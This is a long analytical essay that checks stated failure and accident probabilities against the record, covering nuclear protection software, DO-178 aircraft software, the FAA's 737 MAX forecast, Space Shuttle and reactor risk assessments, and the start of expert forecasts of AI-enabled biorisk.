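Nuclear plants have used digital protection systems since the late 1970s, so the systems' records might show whether assessors' figures were right. In an article for NEI Magazine, the nuclear engineering consultant John Bickel reviewed 208 event reports from 1979 to 2008 on the computers that help determine when to shut down seven American reactors designed by Combustion Engineering. The reports included 76 automatic shutdowns and 40 common-cause failures, in which one cause affects several protections at once.

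Only one of these events involved a hidden software error. Engineers had changed the program so that it would switch to a backup sensor if the main one failed. If the backup failed too, the program would keep using the last good reading indefinitely. Reviewers found the mistake after the software had been running for more than 2,700 hours, and the conditions that would have triggered it never arose.

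Bickel estimated that this error implied a failure probability of 1.83 in 100,000 per demand. The estimate combines the rate at which such errors appeared, the chance of the necessary sensor failures and the 2,700 hours the error lasted. Because it is based on one error, the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate is also very sensitive to how soon someone notices the error. Bickel describes two design errors in older, non-digital equipment at another plant that went unnoticed for about ten years. If the software error had lasted that long, the same calculation would give about 6 in 10,000, worse than Bickel's proposed target of 5 in 10,000 for such systems.

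The shutdowns themselves provide much weaker evidence. Even if all 76 had been genuine demands that the computers met, they would support, with 95% confidence, only a failure probability below about 1 in 26. Bickel reports that the British regulator challenged a much lower figure, 1 in 100,000, for a newer digital system called Teleperm XS. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failure-free demands.

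Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, found that even very good records for similar earlier products increase confidence in a new product only modestly. The main difficulty is knowing how much reliability varies between the products. That requires records from many different products, but the available data usually come from long use of a few. The seven American reactors shared one design, so their record provides little evidence of how reliable a different design would be.

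The newest review is larger but can't provide a failure probability either. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 43 digital failures, 20 of them related to software, among the 1,580 reports that American plants had to send to their regulator from 2016 to 2023. A broader industry database contained 636 potential digital failures from 1997 to 2023, 178 of them involving software. Software errors are much more prominent than in Bickel's data, probably because the review covers many kinds of digital equipment, including turbine controls and monitoring computers.

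These databases do not consistently record how many devices were in use, how long they ran or how many demands they faced. The cause of 61% of the software failures in the industry database is unknown. The 43 reported failures led to 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, but the assessors were estimating the probability that a system would fail to shut down a reactor when necessary, not that it would shut one down unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are not yet good enough for routine reliability estimates, and recommend recording operating hours or demands for each type of device. Real demands on a protection system will remain rare even with better records, so simulated demands like those at Sizewell B are a more practical way to check an assessor's figure.

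## Aircraft certification and the service record

A nuclear protection system may go years without a real demand, but airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year with software on board. Aviation should therefore be a good place to find out whether stricter assurance leads to fewer failures. However, the rules for aircraft software were deliberately written without a failure rate that could be checked against the service record. The clearest percentage comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assumed after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash that 99 out of 100 crews would cope with a known fault.

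### From severity to a software level

Engineers start by working out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that doing the wrong thing, or acting when it shouldn't, is often more dangerous for a function than stopping. The worse the effect of a failure, the lower the probability regulators allow for it, and the higher the assurance level for the software involved.

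| Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

The strictest limit is partly a guess. According to European certification guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause serious accidents no more often than that, or once per 10 million hours. They divided this rate among 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, a number they chose arbitrarily, which gave each failure a limit of once per billion hours.

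To show that a system meets such a limit, *Design for validation* recommends calculating the probability of physical failures and separately establishing that there are no design errors. For software, developers usually follow DO-178, an industry standard. Version B dates from 1992, and version C replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core.

A guide by Timothy Budden in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003) lists the documents that each level requires. Levels A and B require the same documents and differ mainly in how rigorous and independent the verification must be. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program deploys the brakes only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers must show that changing either condition while the other is met changes whether the brakes deploy.

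*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so there is no official figure to check. But regulators accept Level A software for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, where the limit on failure probability is 100 times stricter than for Level B. If the extra work required for Level A justifies that trust, it should make the software much more reliable.

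### Judgement written into standards

Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, objected that such standards turn engineering judgement into lists of techniques for each required level of reliability. The techniques may be useful or even necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient. DO-178's disclaimer addresses only part of this criticism. It removes the unsupported number, but the choice of techniques for each level still rests on judgement.

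Strigini and Fenton illustrate what better evidence could do with two imaginary development processes. A program from the mediocre process has a 21% chance of failing on more than 1 in 10,000 demands. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that chance falls to 5%. For the better process, the chance starts at 5% and falls to 1% after the same tests. In this example, improving the process lowers the chance about as much as 10,000 successful tests do. But few companies could support such a claim about a real process. Strigini and Fenton knew of only two organisations, an IBM unit in Houston and Hitachi in Japan, that even claimed both a repeatable process and measured high reliability. They wanted standards to require companies to collect failure data.

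### Static analysis of the C-130J

According to Granville and Harrison (1998), the British Ministry of Defence commissioned outside static analysis of the safety-critical software in the Hercules C-130J, a military transport aircraft, before taking delivery. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) describes lessons from this kind of work, and Andy German published a version of it in CrossTalk. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014), who had worked on the C-130J analysis, identifies it as the project in German's article. German's figures come from several programs.

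German reports no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which never runs, at both levels. The comparison of anomaly rates is the closest thing to a test of whether stricter levels produce fewer defects. They seem not to, at least for the defects that static analysis finds.

The extra work at Level A may still help. Level A functions may be harder to program, which would hide a benefit. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so the two levels could have similar totals and still differ in dangerous defects. German doesn't give the number of anomalies at each level, so a modest difference might have gone unnoticed. The comparison also doesn't include software written to Level C or D, or to no standard.

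The programming language seemed to matter far more. C programs averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, and Ada programs averaged 25. Programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis, averaged 4. Some of the difference may come from the teams and tasks, and SPARK's tools remove many anomalies before an outside analyst sees the code.

By German's estimate, a military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. At the average anomaly rate for Ada code, those lines would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them with safety implications. Independent analysis cost less than $13 million per aircraft on average, or roughly $100,000 for each safety-related anomaly on these figures.

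Ladkin (2005) reports that he, John McDermid and two other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice delivers fewer than one defect per thousand lines. Even SPARK's anomaly rate is four times that. The specialists were probably counting something narrower, since 1% of German's averages would be between 0.04 and 1.7 per thousand lines. An estimate of how many defects a technique removes therefore can't be scored until everyone agrees on what counts as a defect.

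### What thirty years of flying supports

The service record looks much better than the anomaly rates suggest. Daniels and Tudor write that no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They consider this record of nearly 30 years good evidence that the standard is sufficient.

At best, the service record could show that all the software on board a commercial jet causes fewer than about 1.2 crashes per billion flight hours. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. If that many had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown 2.4 billion hours. If software had caused no crashes in that time, we could have 95% confidence in that limit. This calculation overstates the evidence, because the fleet used to be smaller and many aircraft carried older software. Still,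 regulators allow system failures to cause one crash per 10 million hours overall, which would be about 240 crashes over the same period. Faulty code seems to have caused only a very small fraction of that number.

Hours from many aircraft cannot always be added together, though. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then fail on 29 February 2020. Every copy in the fleet would fail on the same day, so adding more aircraft would not reveal the fault sooner.

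The record also counts destroyed aircraft, not software failures. If backup systems and pilots prevent a crash in 99 out of 100 serious failures, the software could fail 100 times as often as the crash record suggests. Regulators do not rely on the development process alone. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator told a meeting it would not accept good development practice as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. The record is therefore evidence that development practice, backup systems and pilots together prevent crashes. It can't show how much DO-178 contributes, because no comparable fleet has flown without it.

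Software has contributed to accidents by following bad requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main wheels registered the aircraft's weight. Another A320 overran in São Paulo in 2007. One of its thrust levers was not in the required position, so the software did not deploy the spoilers and other stopping aids. Checking code against its requirements, however thoroughly, would not have prevented either problem. Daniels and Tudor put the two 737 MAX crashes in the same category.

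### The crew as the backup

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a false high reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, Boeing considered trained pilots part of the system and the protection against such a failure. German had warned in 2003 that pilots who serve as backup become safety-critical themselves.

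FAA guidance gives pilots four seconds to recognise this kind of failure and react. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic. The committee found references to the test in at least six internal Boeing documents but no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. The result was a good reason to test more crews, although one slow reaction isn't enough to establish how often ordinary crews would fail.

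### The forecast of 15 crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive about the recovery procedure without mentioning MCAS, as FlightGlobal reported. The agency's risk analysis, completed on 3 December, assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) gives the time allowed as 10 seconds, a standard that Boeing's test pilot would also have failed.

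Even with the directive, the analysis forecast more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA's form, which the House Transportation Committee published, lists 2,920.9 expected deaths. That figure is very precise for a forecast that depended on a guess about pilots. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, but this is little reassurance if both used the same assumption about crews.

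The 99% is the share of MCAS failures that crews were supposed to survive. This is close to a stated reliability gain, but it combines the directive's effect with the skill that crews already had. Before the directive, one of the two crews that faced the failure recovered, as the committee's chairman pointed out in a hearing quoted in Angry Bear's *Representative DeFazio taking on Boeing*. If half of all unwarned crews would crash and only 1% of warned crews would, the directive would prevent 98% of the crashes. But two cases are too few to show that half of unwarned crews would crash.

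### How surprising was the second crash?

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive. The House committee described the forecast as one crash every two years, which would give about a 15% chance of a crash in that time. But that rate is an average for a fleet of 4,800, and no more than 387 aircraft were in service. Allowing for the smaller fleet gives a very different answer:

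1. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each makes 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years.
2. The fleet grew from about 250 aircraft to 387 between the directive and the crash, which makes about 107 aircraft-years.
3. The expected number of crashes is 107 / 9,600, or 0.011, so the chance of at least one was about 1.1%.

Another published figure makes the crash look even less likely. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the analysis found a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. At that rate, if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the chance of a second crash by 10 March was about 0.4%.

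The forecast also implies how often MCAS would fail. If 1% of failures lead to a crash, 15 crashes require 1,500 failures, or one per 96 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 1.1 failures should have occurred between the directive and the second crash, and one is known to have occurred. The FAA's estimate of the failure rate looks reasonable, so the assumption about crews is more likely to be the mistake.

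One crew is still very weak evidence about all crews. If 5% of crews would fail, a single test would end in failure one time in 20, so the crash can't rule out a figure of 5%, let alone distinguish 20% from 80%. But it should change the mind of an assessor who gave a 90% chance to the FAA's 1% and a 10% chance to a failure rate of 50%. After one failure, they should raise that 10% to about 85%.

The decision to keep flying depended heavily on this number. If Boeing had kept delivering aircraft at the same pace, the FAA's assumption would have implied about a 3% chance of another crash between the directive and the end of July. If half the crews were expected to fail, the chance would have been about 78%.

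There is also a selection effect. People examined this forecast so closely because a second crash followed it. The FAA regularly makes such analyses, and if it made 90 forecasts that each gave a 1.1% chance of a crash, one crash would be unremarkable. Testing whether the method is calibrated would require comparing all the forecasts with what happened, including those for aircraft that never crashed.

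Later reviews criticised the method itself. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended that decisions take more account of uncertainty. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA lacked measured data on human performance and that its guidance for these analyses was a decade old.

Simulators could supply some of the missing data. To give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of crews would fail to recover, the formula for failure-free testing requires 299 representative crews to be tested and all of them to recover. The tests would also have to be independent of the manufacturer. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure when the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft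 fly again.

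## Predicted and actual accident rates of the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX depended mainly on one assumption about crews. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines hundreds of such assumptions into a single accident probability. Engineers have made these assessments for the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors, and both have had accidents, so we can compare the predictions with the record. Nearly all of this evidence concerns stated failure probabilities. Analysts have also estimated how much each Shuttle redesign reduced the risk, but two losses are too few to check those estimates.

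### From parts to an accident probability

GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists three questions that a PRA addresses: what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts usually answer them in four steps:

1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Each path through the tree ends safely or in an accident.
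3. For each safeguard, they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to faulty parts and human errors. The probabilities for these come from tests, operating records or expert judgement.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path and add up all the paths that end in an accident.

Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can then cool the reactor. Each pump fails on 1 in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, and an accident happens once in 10 million reactor-years. But if one pump failure in 20 has a common cause that also stops the other pump, both fail on about 6 in 10,000 demands, and an accident happens once in 1.7 million reactor-years.

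Analysts can also use the model to calculate how much a safeguard reduces risk. The second pump prevents 99% of accidents if the failures are independent, but only 94% when the common cause is included. If a pump turns out to have been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. In this example, the risk during those months would be 17 times the normal level.

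The total covers only the sequences that someone thought of. If the analysts in the example had overlooked a sequence that causes an accident once in 100,000 reactor-years, the true risk would be 18 times the calculated risk. According to *reactor safety study*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but the probabilities they produced were realistic only when there was enough data and the engineers were imaginative.

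Analysts also leave things out deliberately. NASA's 2009 assessment of the Shuttle excluded payloads, spacewalks and most ground operations (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that reactor assessments assumed plants had no design problems and always complied with safety requirements, although plants reported hundreds of design problems and more than a thousand violations a year.

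Software errors are particularly easy to miss. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes one that engineers found in 1984, shortly before a flight. There was a 1 in 6 chance that two parts of the program would run in the same short cycle and delay commands to the unit that released the boosters and fuel tank. Engineers first thought the unit could handle the delay, but a test showed that it couldn't, and NASA postponed the launch to fix the program. Orr's analysis of such errors later led NASA to add flight software to its risk assessment.

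### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight, when a seal in a booster rocket failed, and Columbia on the 113th, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing.

Before NASA lost its first Shuttle, Challenger, its managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

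*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) and a longer version published later collect other estimates. The last two columns below show what each estimate would imply for 135 flights if the risk had stayed constant.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
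| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| Weatherwax, 1983, from failure data | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |
| NASA managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| Working engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Partial PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
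| Full PRA, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 | 47% |

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% range from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. That range excludes the managers' figure and J. H. Wiggins Co.'s, but it doesn't show which of the other estimates was best. The 2009 assessment also had the advantage of coming after both accidents.

The 1998 figure is 44% lower than the 1995 figure, but the analysts had stopped accounting for how the Shuttle's main elements worked together. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much safer the Shuttle had become.

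Feynman found the same disagreement about the main engines. Managers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a probability of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

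No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of such a record is 64% if the failure probability is 1 in 300 per flight and 7% if it is 2 in 100, so only the consultant's higher figure looks doubtful. The managers may have been right about the engines, though nothing in the test record supported their estimate.

The boosters allow a somewhat better comparison. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. One of the Shuttle's 270 boosters failed. The chance of having at most one failure would be about 25% at a rate of 1 in 100, but only 3% at 1 in 50. Feynman's estimate from similar rockets may have been somewhat pessimistic, but it was far more useful than the managers' confidence.

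### The first flight in hindsight

In 2011, Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* used NASA's latest PRA, which included what engineers had learned from both accidents, to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. Orr quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for STS-133, one of the last. A February 2011 newspaper article quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) gave slightly worse odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

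If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. The rest of the programme looks lucky too. Benjamin and colleagues fit this curve to the recalculated risk:

chance of loss ≈ 0.13 × e^(−0.018 × flight number)

Summing the curve over the first 113 flights gives about six expected losses, but only two occurred. If the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about 5%. NASA may well have been lucky, but the model may also overestimate the early risk. After an accident, analysts have a strong reason to raise their estimate of the probability of its cause, but no comparably dramatic event prompts them to lower their estimates for causes that never destroyed a Shuttle.

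The recalculation also weakens Hamlin and colleagues' 2009 claim that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. Their estimate was for the improved Shuttle, while the record covers all versions. If the early flights really had a risk of about 1 in 10, the average risk across all flights should have been much higher than 1 in 85.

Hamlin and colleagues gave their figure a 90% range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The published 1995 estimate, the unpublished 1998 estimate and the estimate for the first flight all fall outside it. The range describes uncertainty about the parts of that model for one version of the Shuttle, so it doesn't cover a cause of accidents that the model omits or a mistaken assumption about how foam damages a wing.

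NASA knew about foam strikes before one destroyed Columbia. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six similar earlier strikes, the first in 1983 and the last three months before the accident. NASA dismissed the third as an "accepted risk" and failed to notice the fourth and fifth.

A crude calculation before the accident would have put the risk from foam alone at about 1 in 150 per flight, higher than the 1998 estimate for all causes together. There had been six strikes in 112 flights, a rate of 5.4%. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, six harmless strikes leave a 1 in 8 chance that the next is fatal, and multiplying the two gives the risk per flight. Leaving out the two strikes that nobody noticed lowers it only to about 1 in 170. However, it is easier to choose the right cause for such a calculation after the accident.

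### Gains credited to redesign

According to Benjamin and colleagues, the recalculated total risk fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger and by about 35% with the changes after Columbia. Between the two, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the recalculated total risk rose by about 80%.

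Analysts calculated these percentages afterwards, so they aren't the stated gains that this kind of evidence should test. The flight record can't confirm them either. NASA lost one Shuttle in 25 flights before the first redesign and one in 110 flights after it. With 95% confidence, that is compatible with anything from an 18-fold increase in risk to a more than 300-fold reduction.

The assessments give a clearer before-and-after estimate for safeguards against launch debris. Hamlin and colleagues reported that these had cut the risk from debris by 70%, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. They attributed half of the drop to measures that limited foam loss, and half to inspection and repair in orbit and the possibility of rescuing the crew. The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia, all successfully. The chance of losing none of those flights to debris was 92% at the old risk and 97% at the new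 one, so the record provides almost no evidence about the gain. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 840 would take about 2,500 flights without a loss to debris.

Some changes intended as improvements may have done harm. A later article, also called *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), says that an engine upgrade unintentionally increased the risk. NASA also increased the risk when it deliberately disabled the ejection seats.

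### Total risk and recognised risk

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much of the total risk a careful analyst would have missed. For the Shuttle's first flight, their method works as follows:

1. They start with the recalculated total, 1 in 12.
2. They pretend that neither accident has happened. For the two causes involved, debris and booster failure, they replace the early probabilities with those from the end of the programme, about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500.
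3. The total falls to 1 in 42, which represents the risk that a detailed PRA would have recognised at the time.
4. Dividing the full total by the recognised risk gives a ratio of 3.5.

The ratio was about 5 just before Challenger's last flight, and about 3 before the 87th flight, which NASA called STS-86.

The second step is the weakest because it assumes that an analyst in 1981 would have rated the original booster joints as safe as the redesigned ones. Engineers knew before the accident that the seals could fail in the cold, so a good analyst might have given the original joints a higher probability of failure. That would raise the recognised risk and lower the ratio.

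No one estimated 1 in 42 before the first flight, so the ratio of 5 is the error of a hypothetical careful analyst. If the risk before Challenger was about 1 in 10, the managers underestimated it by a factor of 10,000, the engineers by 10, and Weatherwax by 3.5.

Older launchers had no PRAs to adjust, so Benjamin and colleagues used failure records. They estimated the failure rate from the number of launches needed to produce ten failures. For example, the American Atlas rocket failed ten times in its first 19 flights, a rate of 53%. They then took the recognised risk to be the failure rate reached once the early problems had gone.

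| Programme | Total risk divided by recognised risk | Basis for the recognised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle before flight 25 | 5 | Modern PRA with two causes adjusted |
| Shuttle before flight 87 | 3 | Modern PRA with two causes adjusted |
| Early Molniya and Soyuz | 10 | Later failure record |
| Early Atlas | 3 | Later failure record |
| Early Delta | 1 | Later failure record |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Prediction published in 1975 |

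Only the reactors' ratio compares the accident record with a prediction made beforehand. The launchers' ratios show how much rockets improved. That is a reasonable guide to how many problems the designers had missed, but they might have expected many early failures.

The choice of programmes also affects the ratio. The Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. Delta was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Counting Thor's launches with Delta's would give a much higher ratio.

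A wider sample in the later version by Benjamin and colleagues shows a similar pattern on average. In the first five launches of each of 15 systems, 21 of 75 launches failed, or 28%, compared with about 7% of all launches. But individual systems differed a lot. Europe's Ariane failed in 2 of its first 5 launches and 8 of 117 overall, whereas Ukraine's Zenit failed in none of its first 5 and 5 of 30 overall.

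Experts have also been too pessimistic about spaceflight. During the Apollo programme, one estimate implied that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely, but no Apollo astronaut died in space. A sample of programmes that had unexpected accidents will tend to leave out overestimates of risk like this one.

### Three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years

Nuclear experts were estimating accident probabilities before they had probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated US nuclear power, polled experts about an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the experts put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody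 knew the exact probability or ever would.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The actual rate was therefore about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

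With only three accidents, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 is just inside the low end of this range, so the study may have been right, but at that rate there would be only a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time. The ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate could plausibly be anything from just below 1 to about 12.

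Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it. Counting its three core melts separately would bring the total to five and the ratio to nearly 7, but the melts were hardly independent.

The upper figure of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A period that ends soon after an accident tends to have a high rate. The next 11,000 reactor-years had one accident, which is less than twice the predicted rate. The fall could reflect learning, since operators improved their control rooms after Three Mile Island, but there were too few accidents to distinguish learning from luck.

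The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. According to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, even Three Mile Island was not of a type that the study had analysed, and the accident there happened after only about 500 reactor-years of operation. At the predicted rate, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2.5%. Applying the study confidently to every kind of reactor would have required a further assumption that the study could not support.

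Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study was nearly right about the risks it recognised. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor control-room instruments, which the study had not considered, and Chernobyl to operator actions that no risk analysis then covered. That leaves one accident from a recognised cause, Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. But they had to classify the accidents in hindsight, and they acknowledge that some people would put Fukushima among the underappreciated risks, which would leave no accidents from recognised causes.

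A review group in the late 1970s could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. This seems a fairer criticism than saying the probabilities were off by a factor of 4, because three accidents are too few to establish that ratio.

By the end of 2024, the world's reactors had added roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt. This lowered the observed rate to three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,700, which is three times the predicted rate. If the prediction were correct, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be about 8%.

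### How large a margin to add

NASA routinely requires reserves for a spacecraft's cost, schedule and mass because early estimates have proved too low. It had no such requirement for accident probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues propose one, with a margin that depends on how a system was developed. Their margin ratio is the unrecognised risk divided by the recognised risk, so it is one less than the corresponding ratio in the previous table.

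| Kind of system | Margin ratio | Multiply the calculated risk by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or other cycles of use, with risk that has clearly levelled off | 0 | 1 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and priority for safety | about 1 | 2 |
| New, with moderate time pressure, or with new technology and significant time pressure but priority for safety | about 2 | 3 |
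| New technology, significant time pressure and no priority for safety over cost or schedule | about 4 | 5 |
| New technology far beyond experience, extreme time pressure and low priority for safety | up to 9 | up to 10 |

The designers then have to meet a stricter limit:

permitted calculated risk = maximum acceptable risk / (1 + margin ratio)

If NASA accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a new vehicle and applies a margin ratio of 4, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. The remaining 4 in 500 allows for causes that analysts missed or underestimated.

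Benjamin and colleagues justify the row for familiar technology with Delta's record, but the row is more cautious than that record, because Delta's ratio of 1 implies no margin. They base the row with a ratio of 4 on the Shuttle and, more loosely, on reactors and studies of human error. They describe the figures as guidelines and prefer better data where it exists.

They also restrict the margins to full PRAs whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems. This condition is essential because a margin can allow for causes missing from a careful calculation but can't make a guess reliable. For example, multiplying the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 by 5 gives 1 in 20,000, which is still far too optimistic. The same limit would apply to a margin added to an estimated risk from an AI system, and none of these ratios comes from AI.

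The rule for dropping the margin is less convincing. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of each launcher halved about every 40 flights, because engineers fixed each problem after it appeared. At that rate, about a tenth of the original risk would remain after 125 flights. But Columbia was lost on the Shuttle's 113th flight.

Hamlin's analysis explains why counting flights can mislead. The Shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after engineers understood what was causing most of it. A successful flight reduces the risk only if someone learns from it and changes something, and NASA had flown repeatedly with damaged seals and falling foam. A margin should therefore depend on which problems engineers have found and fixed, as well as how often the system has flown.

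Rockets that fly more often could provide a better test. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) applied this kind of analysis to a launcher that NASA was considering for crews. To test a forecast as well as a growth curve, analysts would have to publish the calculated risk and the margin before the flights and not revise either as results come in.

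## Experts forecasting the effects of AI models and safeguards in biology

AI models have no long accident record like those of rockets and reactors, so estimates of how much they add to the risk of a disaster rely heavily on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run two surveys on the risks of AI in biology. In one, respondents estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, but nobody has been able to check those estimates. The other asked how much AI models would help beginners in a laboratory, and a randomised trial has measured the actual effect.

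### The estimated effect of safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

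They then asked the same question under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026. One was that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Under that assumption, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, and the generalists gave similar answers.

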